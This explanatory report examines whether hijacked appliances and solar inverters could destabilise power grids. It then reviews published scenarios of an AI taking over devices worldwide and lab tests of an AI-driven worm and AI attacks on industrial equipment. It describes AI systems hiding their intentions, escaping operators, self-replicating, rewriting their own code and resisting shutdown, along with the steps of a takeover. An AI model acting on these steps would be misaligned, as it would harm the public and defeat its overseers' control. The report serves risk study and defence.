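The same 1% rise caused no outage in a model of the Polish grid from 2004, when fewer lines were heavily loaded. A 10% rise in that model caused 11 line failures and cut off 46% of demand. Soltan and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends greatly on the state of the grid at the time. They also found that a grid restarting after a blackout is more vulnerable, because operators first restart it in separate sections, each with little stored energy.

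An intruder might also raise demand to make money. In the simulations, a 5% rise in demand at peak hours increased the cost of running the Polish grid by up to 20%, because the operator had to buy expensive reserve power. The owner of a reserve power station could profit from that, though the intruder would need to control about a million air conditioners.

### Simulations with more of the grid's protections

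Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, repeated the exercise with more of the equipment that protects a real grid. They included automatic load shedding, which in Texas disconnects 5% of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, a total of 15% at 58.9 Hz and a total of 25% at 58.3 Hz. They also modelled the delays before relays disconnect overloaded lines, and calculated changes in frequency and power flow together.

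In the nine-bus model, all the generators disconnected when demand rose by 15% and the relays shed no load. With load shedding as the only change, the relays cut off 15% of demand, the frequency recovered and every generator kept running.

Huang and colleagues then used a model of a real North American grid, which they had agreed not to name. It had more than 5,000 buses, and one per cent of its demand was 823 MW.

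| Simulation | Sudden change in demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues, western US model | +30% | All generators disconnect |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2008 | +1% | 86% of demand loses supply |
| Soltan and colleagues, Poland 2004 | +10% | 46% of demand loses supply |
| Huang and colleagues, large grid | +1% | No customers lose supply |
| Huang and colleagues, large grid | +10% | Relays shed 5% of demand |
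| Huang and colleagues, large grid | +30% | Relays shed up to 25%, and regions drift to different frequencies |
| Huang and colleagues, large grid | −30% | A quarter of generation disconnects, then the frequency recovers |

The 10% rise would require more than eight million air conditioners and the 30% rise about 24 million. Neither caused a total blackout, but in one of the harsher tests the frequency reached 61.7 Hz, just below the 61.8 Hz at which generators disconnect immediately. The simulations covered only a short period, and Huang and colleagues say operators might need to take further action afterwards, especially if the grid had split into regions.

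### Why the results differ

The treatment of overloaded lines explains part of the difference. The Polish simulations removed a line when it carried more than its rated capacity. In the later model, a relay acted only when the current exceeded twice the line's normal limit, and it acted faster on larger overloads. With the published settings, a line at three times its limit disconnects in just under a second, while a line at one and a half times stays in service. Real lines can carry some extra current for a while, but they heat up and sag, and may then touch a tree. The Polish simulations therefore probably removed lines too readily, though the later model may leave them in service somewhat too long.

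The two teams also disagree about how much spare capacity a grid has. Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise in demand could cause a blackout in any grid run under the N−1 rule. In Texas, 1% of peak demand is about 700 MW, while the operator keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together. Huang's team inferred that the 2008 Polish model did not meet the rule. Soltan and colleagues had pointed out that extra demand in many places strains the lines differently from the loss of one generator, so a grid can have enough reserves and still overload a line. They acknowledged that their results for line failures may reflect only the worst case, because they had not fully modelled load shedding.

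Huang and colleagues assumed that the hijacked appliances were spread evenly over the grid. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, confirmed that the protections usually contain an evenly spread change. But concentrating extra demand at weak points in a 39-bus model of the New England grid often caused a blackout. Conventional load shedding disconnects customers throughout the grid, so it may not relieve the area with the shortage. When the researchers changed the relays to disconnect customers first where the voltage was falling fastest, the attacks succeeded far less often.

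Shekari and colleagues assumed a capable intruder who controlled 150,000 devices of 3 kW each (450 MW in a model with about 6,100 MW of demand) and had good information about the state of the grid. Errors in that information made the attacks less effective. *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks* describes another defence, in which operators choose how much each power station generates so that no line overloads immediately after a sudden change in demand.

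Work from 2025 suggests that smaller grids tolerate less disruption. Maksud and Lakshminarayana used a model released by Britain's grid operator, with about 40,000 MW of demand. A sudden rise of 1,027 MW near London, or 2.6%, triggered load shedding. With 500 MW of fast-acting batteries, it took a rise of 1,541 MW. In both cases, shedding 5% of demand stopped the fall in frequency. In 2019, the real grid lost about 1,900 MW before its frequency fell to the load-shedding threshold, so the 1,027 MW figure is probably too low.

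*Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source simulator that also includes the grid's communication network. Some of the controls that restore frequency depend on messages sent over that network, and the earlier simulations largely treated it as reliable.

### How many heaters would it take?

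EU rules require the operators of continental Europe's shared grid to plan for a sudden imbalance of 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Switching on 1.5 million 2 kW heaters at once would cause an imbalance that large. Three million TV boxes and routers, about as many devices as police found in four botnets in March 2026, would draw 30 MW at 10 watts each, or 1% of that amount. Most of them would already be on, so switching on the rest would add even less.

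A sudden change in power equal to the reserve should not cause a blackout, because the reserve exists to absorb it. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that an intruder would have to control 2 to 3.5 times the reserve to shift the European frequency by 1 Hz, depending on demand at the time. That is 6,000 to 10,500 MW, or 3 to 5.25 million heaters. If the frequency fell to 49 Hz, relays would begin to disconnect customers. Below 47.5 Hz, a blackout becomes hard to avoid, according to European guidelines cited by Soltan and colleagues.

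These sums assume that every heater is off. On a cold evening many will already be running, so an intruder could not use them to add demand. If a third were running, an intruder would need to control 2.25 million heaters to add 3,000 MW. The heaters would also have to respond within seconds, since a slower rise gives power stations time to adjust. Soltan and colleagues note that some air conditioners need 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power. All the appliances would also have to be on the same grid, but botnets are usually spread over many countries.

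Other omissions make the sums understate the risk. A power station failure an hour before the attack may have used up part of the reserve, or the grid may have little stored energy on a sunny afternoon. The sums also treat the grid as a single point, but extra demand in one city could overload nearby lines long before the whole continent ran short of reserves.

An intruder might not need a botnet if one company's servers can control enough appliances. Soltan and colleagues calculated that smart thermostats in North American homes could control 35,000 MW of demand in 2018, assuming two 1 kW air conditioners per home. No single maker had access to all of these thermostats, but one with a tenth of the market could have switched 3,500 MW from its own servers. Its customers would have been on several separate grids.

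An attacker who could only interfere with legitimate commands might also do harm. In the German study's simulations, delaying the commands that control household equipment disturbed demand more, and for longer, than blocking them.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

A grid can collapse without an intruder or a shortage of power. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after the voltage in the Spanish grid rose too high. Power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and the grid lost more than 2,000 MW of generation in about 20 seconds. Some of those plants had been helping to keep the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected.

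The peninsula's grid then fell out of step with the rest of Europe's, and the main lines to France disconnected. Relays disconnected customers, but this could not stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps restore the frequency but also tends to raise the voltage. Portugal restored its grid around midnight and Spain at about four the next morning. Investigators for Europe's grid operators treated the blackout as a failure of voltage control, and the Spanish government found no evidence of a cyberattack.

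The first power losses were smaller than Europe's 3,000 MW reserve. Reserve power does not by itself control voltage, so an attack smaller than the reserve can still be a serious danger.

### Solar inverters

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Its firmware determines how much power it supplies, how it reacts to changes in frequency and voltage, and when it disconnects. Many manufacturers can change these settings or install new firmware from their own servers.

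Switching off 5 kW of solar output disturbs the grid's frequency about as much as switching on 5 kW of heaters. Switching off about 600,000 home inverters of that size at full output would therefore remove as much power as the European reserve can supply, though at night they would have no output to lose. An inverter's firmware can also affect how it supports the grid's voltage, a function heaters don't have.

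A few companies dominate the market for solar inverters. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that Huawei made 29% of the inverters shipped worldwide in 2022, followed by two other Chinese companies, Sungrow and Ginlong Solis. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents European competitors, estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200,000 MW of solar capacity in Europe. That total covers many makers and includes inverters that may never have been connected to the internet. But an intruder who controlled just 1.5% of that capacity, at full output, would control as much power as the reserve provides.

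A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe found that more than a dozen inverter makers, including Western ones, each controlled well over 3,000 MW of capacity. Their servers would be attractive targets even if every maker were honest. That year the security firm Forescout reported 46 flaws in products and services from Sungrow, Growatt and the German maker SMA, some of which could have let an outsider take over customers' accounts or devices. The makers have since issued fixes.

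In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that American specialists had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and batteries and found communication parts, including mobile radios, that the product documents did not list. Such a radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall and reach the device. A week later, a Danish energy industry group said it had found unexplained components in imported circuit boards for energy equipment.

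These reports are hard to check, because Reuters' sources did not name the makers or say how many devices the specialists had examined, and nobody has made the parts available for others to test. The radios may also have been harmless. A maker may fit one for remote monitoring, or use the same circuit board in several products and leave the radio unused in some. The US Department of Energy said that undocumented functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know about them. A hidden radio would matter most to a power company that had cut its inverters off from the maker, because in an ordinary home the maker usually has an open connection already.

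There is better evidence that a maker's restrictions can stop inverters from working. In November 2024, some Deye inverters in the United States and elsewhere shut down and displayed a message saying they were not approved for use there. Deye, a Chinese company, was in a commercial dispute with its American partner, Sol-Ark. The number of affected inverters is unknown, and the grid continued to work normally.

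### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snow, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturing company and a power station that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The team compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

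At the farms, the intruders damaged the remote terminal units and other equipment where each site connects to the grid. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The intruders also had enough access to interrupt generation. CERT Polska says that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time.

Digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said in January that the attack came "very close to a blackout", according to europe.pub. CERT Polska's account is more convincing on this point because it draws on an assessment of the grid. An attack on more farms, or the same attack when the grid was already short of power, might have had a different result.

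At the large power station, security software blocked a program meant to erase data. Intruders caused more physical disruption at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. They stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but staff responded quickly and customers kept their heating. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the intrusion to a private mobile network whose settings let any device on it contact any other. Many Polish organisations use the same settings, so one mistake could expose several plants.

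CERT Polska blames the attack on a group it links to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firms ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group.

The intruders attacked equipment at individual farms and did not use an inverter maker's servers. Much of that equipment still had factory passwords, and the damage was at least partly automated, as in the French supermarkets. An intruder with access to a maker's servers could reach far more sites, but no public report describes anyone using such access to switch off solar power across a grid.

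## What scenarios have been proposed in which one AI system takes over devices worldwide?

Published scenarios fall into four types. In the first, people release malware that adapts to many kinds of device. In the second, an AI system seizes devices to pursue its own aims. In the third, owners lawfully give an AI control because they find it useful, and it then makes a serious mistake or turns against them. In the fourth, people depend so heavily on computers that they can't feed themselves or keep warm when the computers stop, whether or not anyone controls the machines.

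Few of these scenarios are mainly about devices. Most come from writing on whether AI could kill or overpower humanity, where hijacked machines are one means among several, and there is often little detail on how the hijacking would work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically leave out the concrete physical steps leading to catastrophe.

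### Malware that people release

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) gives the most direct account of hijacked hardware. It describes a "narrow AI virus", a program that lacks general human intelligence but is very good at a few tasks, such as finding security flaws and writing deceptive emails. The virus might imitate a conversation between two colleagues to persuade one of them to open an infected file. It could also adapt itself to different hardware, but could not make itself more intelligent.

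In Turchin and Denkenberger's account, people create the virus. A state might build it to damage an enemy's infrastructure, and it might later spread worldwide by accident. Many such viruses might also appear at almost the same time. Another of their scenarios is ransomware that keeps the money it extorts and pays people to install it on other computers and write new features for it. Such a program could keep improving even if it could not write code itself.

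The harm the virus could do depends on how widespread the affected machines are and how powerful each one is. Even a few affected control systems for nuclear weapons would be dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger also mention military robots, aircraft, cars, factories, home electrical systems and laboratory machines that make biological material, but omit some targets to avoid giving terrorists ideas. In 2018 they thought few computer control systems could directly harm people, but they expected automation to create many more.

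They conclude that an attack on only one of these domains would not cause extinction. Civilization could end if one virus, or several together, designed to do as much damage as possible, reached almost all computerized systems. An attack on billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots might cause extinction, but far fewer such robots exist.

Botnets already control millions of devices without any AI, but they mostly use them to send data. To cause physical damage with many kinds of machine, a virus would have to find a harmful command for each model of machine. Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario depends on a narrow AI that could do this for a very wide range of equipment, and they don't explain how it would learn to.

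Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, gives a similar warning that does not assume a program can plan or adapt. *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, which he wrote a few months after the Mirai attack on Dyn, compares the Internet of Things to a robot the size of the world. Sensors are its eyes and ears, actuators are its hands and feet, and computers in devices and data centres connect the two. Nobody designed this robot, and it has no central brain and no single goal. It is dangerous because its computers act on physical things. A crash that would lose an office worker's spreadsheet could kill someone if it happened in a pacemaker.

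Schneier also argues that the internet lets one skilled attacker do the work for many unskilled ones. He writes that a dozen attack tools were using Mirai's code within a week of its release. Buyers and sellers have little reason to pay for better security, because a hijacked camera usually harms strangers.

Schneier's later book, *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, extends the warning to devices that people do not normally think of as critical infrastructure. In a passage quoted in a review of the book, he mentions driverless cars and medical devices, where an attacker may be able to use one flaw against every unit of a model. He also mentions ever larger botnets. But he does not say that anyone could command the whole robot. Different people control its parts, so he is warning more about many separate attacks and accidents than about a single takeover.

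### An AI that seizes devices for its own ends

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists hacking among the "cognitive superpowers" that could let an AI overpower humanity. The others include planning, manipulating people, making money and developing new technology. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. An AI with the hacking superpower could therefore break into some computers even if all the world's defenders worked together to protect them.

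Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build an AI that helps improve itself. The AI then does most of that work, and its intelligence rises very quickly. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping from its operators if it has to. It acts openly only in the last phase. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of Bostrom's chapter, hacking mostly helps the AI get other things, such as money or military robots. The plan does not depend on controlling appliances or factory equipment.

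In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says the secret phase could last for years or decades. An AI that does not age could keep collecting resources, knowledge and influence until it faced very little opposition.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to threats from AI, describes a faster illustrative scenario. An AI research assistant becomes far more intelligent than the best human scientists within days or months. AI agents study new weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. A pandemic then disrupts infrastructure worldwide, making it harder for the government to find and stop the AI. The pandemic causes the machines to fail, so the AI does not need to hack them.

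Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI would not need to be superintelligent, because its owners could run so many copies of it. Creating an AI, which engineers call training, takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can do at a computer. He supposes that it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run it for

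10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year, a number equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The figures come from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, with assumptions that put the arrival of such an AI at around 2036.

In Karnofsky's scenario, copies of an AI system could earn money, rent more servers, and recruit people through deception, threats or genuine promises. They would need what he calls a headquarters, where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. From there they might build military equipment, develop pathogens, or infiltrate computers so thoroughly that they could disable or control most other people's equipment. Only the last of these is a takeover of devices, and Karnofsky does not describe how it would work on different kinds of machines.

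He leaves aside why AIs would attack people, and assumes that they would cooperate with one another if they did. He thinks competition between AI companies would then offer little protection, because the companies' AIs would be working together. Cooperation is a large assumption, since copies working for different owners on different tasks might not share a goal, and some might report the others.

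Turchin and Denkenberger expect an escaped AI to have enemies among other AIs. They estimate that about 100 teams are trying to build a general AI and that their successes will be spread evenly over two years, so the second AI would arrive about seven days after the first. The first AI's owners could also make another copy of it to hunt for the one that escaped. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore think an AI would do better to cooperate with its owners for as long as possible, since it would not have to use resources on hiding and fighting.

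In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked an online forum how an AI on an internet-connected computer could gain control of substantial physical resources. One answer in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* describes an AI that breaks into computers with known flaws and searches them for passwords and signing keys. The AI uses a large software company's key to send out an update and takes control of the computers that install it. Eventually it controls nearly every computer, and uses them to think, suppress news of its existence and operate factory robots.

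Another participant replied that breaking equipment is much easier than making useful things with it. Stuxnet ruined centrifuges in Iran, but its makers could not have used it to run the Iranian nuclear programme remotely and build weapons. The factory robots in the story would also be hard to put to use, because engineers program much of that equipment separately for each plant. A third participant complained that MIRI was asking for scary stories, since it had not specified the available technology, the AI's motives, or its need for energy and hardware.

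### An AI that owners put in charge

Owners may give an AI control of their equipment, in which case it wouldn't need to break in. Karnofsky expects companies to do this on a large scale because it will be profitable. AIs might operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones, and behave well for years until they saw a chance to act together.

Schneier, in *The World as a Robot* (2023), expected companies to start connecting language models to sensors and actuators in 2024. He describes a central system that drives many cars at once, and industrial systems that order their own supplies and call in people for repairs. He writes that if such AIs run everything, it matters a great deal who controls them. He compares this to an industry in which all the lawyers or executive assistants work for the same agency.

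An AI could give the same harmful command by mistake or because it had turned against its owners, but the repair would be different. An AI that has misjudged something has no particular reason to hide the problem or resist being switched off. One that has turned against its owners may have waited until repair would be hardest, and may go on giving false reports. Turchin and Denkenberger, in their paper's table of risks, list a wrong command to a robotic army and the early adoption of untested AI as dangers that come from people, and neither danger requires an AI with aims of its own.

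In a scenario that Kalra and Boudreaux call CyberChain Reaction, organizations rapidly adopt an AI that sharply reduces incidents. Then hospitals, ports and other infrastructure slow to a crawl, people lose trust in the AI, and operators take systems offline. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates that the economic damage would fall between that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Hurricane Maria in 2017, assuming that only the United States is affected.

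People could also lose control gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe institutions that hand over important decisions to AI until people no longer have a realistic way to take them back. They add that delegation does not have to end this way, because people may keep the right to overrule the AI and the means to replace it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) calls this kind of danger accumulative, as opposed to decisive events such as a sudden takeover. In its main example, many smaller harms add up, including the spread of insecure refrigerators and other household devices, which criminals use to steal identities and assemble botnets.

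Lawful control is easier for an AI to gain than control by the other routes, because the owners supply the passwords and connections. But no single AI has this authority worldwide. To get it, an AI would need permission to operate equipment from rival companies in many countries. Many companies might instead use separate copies of the same AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that shared models can make failures correlated, so the copies might all make the same mistake without communicating.

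### Collapse without working computers

Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a catastrophe in which machines stop working. They expect power generation, transport and food production, which used to work without computers, to become completely dependent on them. A shutdown would then leave people without food, heating or medicine. Nuclear plants, stores of spent fuel and dams could become dangerous if staff could not maintain them. They compare civilization to a living body, in which a very small injury can eventually kill every cell.

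An attacker would need less skill to cause this collapse than to take over the devices, and a faulty update might start it without an attacker. But the failure would have to outlast people's stocks of food and fuel, and people would have to be unable to repair the equipment or do its work by hand. Turchin and Denkenberger are predicting how dependent people will become, and they give no figure for how long an outage society could survive.

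Karnofsky considers society more resilient. He points out that civilization survived two world wars and enormous technological change without seeming close to collapse. He worries about AI because it could plan and act against people, which a failed computer cannot do.

### The takeover argument step by step

The stories in which an AI takes command rely on much the same reasoning, which can be written as six steps:

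1. Access: the AI gets some devices to accept its commands, through a security flaw, a stolen key or permission from the owner.
2. Spread across different devices: it gains control of many makes and models with different uses.
3. Hidden persistence: it keeps this control, without anyone noticing and removing it, until it is ready to act.
4. Coordinated command: it gives the devices orders that work together.
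5. Decisive physical effect: the orders cause so much damage, or give the AI so much force, that people cannot resist it.
6. Failure of human recovery: people cannot disconnect, repair or replace the equipment in time, and the AI can keep itself running.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that, in arguments of this kind, evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. A virus that infects a million cameras has completed the first step and perhaps part of the second. Some scenarios can skip steps. An AI does not need to break in if it already has permission to run a company's equipment, or to hide if it is making a mistake.

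| Author | Steps the author argues for | Steps the author assumes or does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger, on the virus | Access, spread, physical effect, and failed recovery after a surprise attack | Hidden persistence and coordinated command |
| Bostrom | Hidden persistence, as the choice of a good planner | Access and spread, which follow from the hacking superpower |
| Karnofsky | Access, hidden persistence, physical effect through numbers and weapons, failed recovery | Spread across different devices, and cooperation among the AIs |
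| Yampolskiy | Hidden persistence | An AI capable of the other steps |
| Schneier | Access and physical harm | The other steps, because he does not predict a single takeover |

Some of the arguments are much more detailed than others. Karnofsky's argument that AIs could gain access to devices rests largely on his general impression that security flaws are widespread, which the botnets and the refrigeration attacks support. None of the arguments shows that an AI could win by controlling only existing appliances and industrial equipment. Karnofsky's AIs could also use weapons, and Turchin and Denkenberger's most extreme case requires billions of robots.

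Current AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios says they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Experiments with AI-driven worms and industrial equipment test some of these abilities separately.

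### Can one AI use so many different machines?

The variety of devices is an obstacle to any worldwide takeover. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that a program with some AI could adapt as it spreads. This is plausible for equipment with published manuals and standard commands, and an AI coding tool has already helped decipher the DJI vacuum cleaner app. Adaptation is less plausible for a chemical plant whose engineers wrote their own control program. The AI would have to learn what each valve does, and a mistake while learning could reveal its presence.

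An AI could also avoid much of this work by taking over manufacturers' servers, but it would have to get into a great many of them to control a large share of the world's devices.

Another objection is that most connected devices can do little physical damage. Schneier answers that some ordinary products, such as cars and medical devices, can do a great deal. Large numbers of electric heaters could also disturb a power grid. But these answers apply only to certain kinds of equipment.

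An AI could still use weak devices to relay messages or hide where the messages come from. The devices would be much less useful for running the AI itself, because a small microcontroller has far too little memory for a large language model. The forum story in which an AI thinks with the machines it has seized is therefore more plausible for servers and office computers than for thermostats. An AI that controlled thermostats would have to run in a data centre or on other large computers, where people could look for it.

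### Can people disconnect the devices or the AI?

Turchin and Denkenberger accept that turning off the most vulnerable systems could prevent a catastrophe if AI viruses appeared gradually, which would also give antivirus companies time to prepare. They think a sudden breakthrough or a synchronized surprise attack would be much harder to survive. People hunting an escaped AI might shut down the internet, turn off electricity worldwide or even use nuclear weapons, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect that an AI able to escape would have prepared for these measures.

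Karnofsky suggests several ways the AIs could get and keep servers to run on. They might rent servers through human allies, or deceive a company into thinking that its own servers were doing useful work. They might also split up among several places, or defend one so well that governments hesitated to attack it. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to open fighting very quickly. Sienicki and Sienicki give similar reasons to doubt that a simple off switch would work. The system may run in many places, people may depend on it, and they may detect the danger too late.

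The owner of a device can often cut its connection without knowing where the commands come from, and a shopkeeper could unplug a freezer. But owners would have to notice the attack in time, and stopping a worldwide attack would require millions of people to act. Some French shops took hours to notice the attack on their freezers. Some equipment also cannot stay disconnected for long without causing the shortages that people were trying to avoid.

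### Could an AI survive without people?

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records one speaker's argument that AI's need for electricity, chips and people to repair its machines would prevent human extinction. The speaker expects AI to become superintelligent before it can maintain itself, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would stop running while some humans survived.

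Authors who take the danger seriously mostly answer that the AI would solve this problem first. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes an AI that researches robotics and chip manufacturing so that it can rebuild the infrastructure it needs. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs build factories and pay or threaten people to help them. In Yampolskiy's, the AI could simply wait. These replies are consistent, but they require a much larger takeover. An AI that needs mines, power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them has to control a substantial economy, and breaking into existing devices would provide only a small part of it.

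Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND also treats independence from people as a requirement. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes his team's study of how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to cause extinction, and concludes that this would be very hard but not impossible. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems such as chemical factories, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and be able to carry on without people. Vermeer says it would fail if any one of these conditions were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

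Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI would not have to hurry, because once people had lost control, it would have billions of years to finish whatever it planned. But this assumes that people would never regain control, which is the last and perhaps least certain step of the takeover argument. Vermeer was also asking only about extinction. People could survive in large numbers and permanently lose their say over the future, which Sienicki and Sienicki count as a separate kind of catastrophe.

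An AI's dependence on people matters most if the AI has long-term aims, because it then has a reason to keep power stations and repair crews working. This dependence would not restrain malware designed only to destroy. An AI might also damage its own electricity supply through a serious mistake, and would then stop working along with everything else.

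## How much of such a takeover can AI systems carry out today?

In the laboratory, AI systems can already carry out several parts of a takeover, including breaking into different kinds of computer, copying themselves to the machines they capture and sending commands to industrial equipment. AI is known to have done less in real attacks. People have used it to search a water utility's network and to write programs that communicate with industrial controllers, but neither case led to any known physical damage. The laboratory tests also differed from a real attack. In one, researchers had put a flaw in every computer, and in another, people approved each dangerous action.

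### A worm that works out each attack

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier, so that attack failed on updated computers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*) built a worm that instead uses a language model to examine each machine it finds, look for a weakness and write an attack for it. If the attack fails, the model tries something else.

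The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone can run a copy. It came out in 2025 and fits in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. When the worm captures a machine with such a chip, it can install its own copy of the model there. Captured machines without such a chip send their requests to the machines running the model. Because the worm runs its own copies, no AI company can cut it off by closing an account, as one could if the worm used that company's commercial model.

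In earlier evaluations, researchers had judged models this small too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues thought the models could reason well enough but lacked information, so they built a program around the model. The program splits an attack into stages, records what has failed and supplies reference material on known flaws.

The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines. Each time, it started from one captured machine with no information about the others and ran for seven days without human help.

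| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identifies the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gains full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm starts a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 machines whose flaws the worm had identified. The 23.1 machines it exploited are 70% of the network's 33.

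Single attempts to take control succeeded 44% of the time. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the right flaw and chosen a suitable method, but the attack code was faulty. The worm made up for these failures by trying again. Its copies divided the targets among themselves and shared the passwords they found, so one copy could take control of a machine after another had failed.

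The researchers also set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm received published descriptions of the flaws while it was running, and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners may therefore have only days to install a fix before an AI can use a newly announced flaw. That speed matters less for embedded computers that never receive updates, such as some of the refrigeration controllers in France, because an intruder can use flaws that have been public for years.

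### What the test network left out

The researchers had put at least one flaw in every machine in the network. None of the machines had security software that would block an attack, and nobody was trying to remove the worm. Guan and colleagues say their results therefore measure how well the worm can attack a vulnerable machine, and do not show whether it could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones or survive while defenders worked against it.

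To see how much the first condition matters, suppose that only one machine in 20 had a usable flaw, and that the worm did as well against those machines as it did in the test. It would capture 0.05 × 0.62, or about 3%, of the network. That would be one machine in a network of 33, or about 300 in a company with 10,000. This calculation leaves out stolen passwords, which might let the worm into machines that have no flaw.

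The AI worm was also much slower than Mirai, which took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. The AI worm needed days to reach about 20 machines. It spread at a roughly steady rate at first and then slowed, even though more copies were running. In these runs, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of their own GPUs, so a worm that had to find its own GPUs might take longer. An attacker could avoid much of the delay by having a model work out one attack and then using an ordinary script to repeat it on every identical device.

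Because of the shared pool, the main runs did not show that the worm could run entirely on captured machines. In a separate test, it installed the model and started a new copy of itself on a GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. Five of the 33 machines in the network counted as GPU machines, but an ordinary home has no chip with enough memory to qualify. A worm spreading among household devices would therefore have to stay in contact with a few powerful computers elsewhere, and defenders could concentrate on finding those.

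The paper says that the network included IoT devices, but all 33 machines were simulated computers running versions of Linux or Windows. Many small embedded computers run neither and have no room for a copy of the worm. The worm might still send commands to such a device from a captured computer, as an intruder did with the freezers, but the experiment included no physical equipment to test this.

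The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, so the experiment provides little evidence about the long period of secrecy that some takeover scenarios depend on. It does give a reason to distrust safety limits that run on the same machine as an AI, because several times the worm rewrote its own code after an attempt failed. The researchers had placed the barriers that contained the worm outside the virtual machines, where it could not change them.

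Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. In an earlier comparison by the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, nearly every AI model did very well against a flaw that the testers had planted, but all nine advanced models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of widely used software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. However, in July 2026, two OpenAI models did use an unknown flaw to leave a test environment and then broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, according to Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party* (2026). Most of the machines in Guan's network had flaws that were already well known, as do a great many connected devices.

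### Tests on industrial equipment

Booz Allen then tested whether AI models could operate machinery, and published the results on 6 October 2026. The tests took place in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that imitated a factory. The laboratory had hundreds of computers and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its network was divided into office, intermediate and production zones, as in a working plant.

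The testers told the models which parts of the network to work in and gave them general directions, but no program code or engineering documents. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the zone with the industrial controls. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights and moved it.

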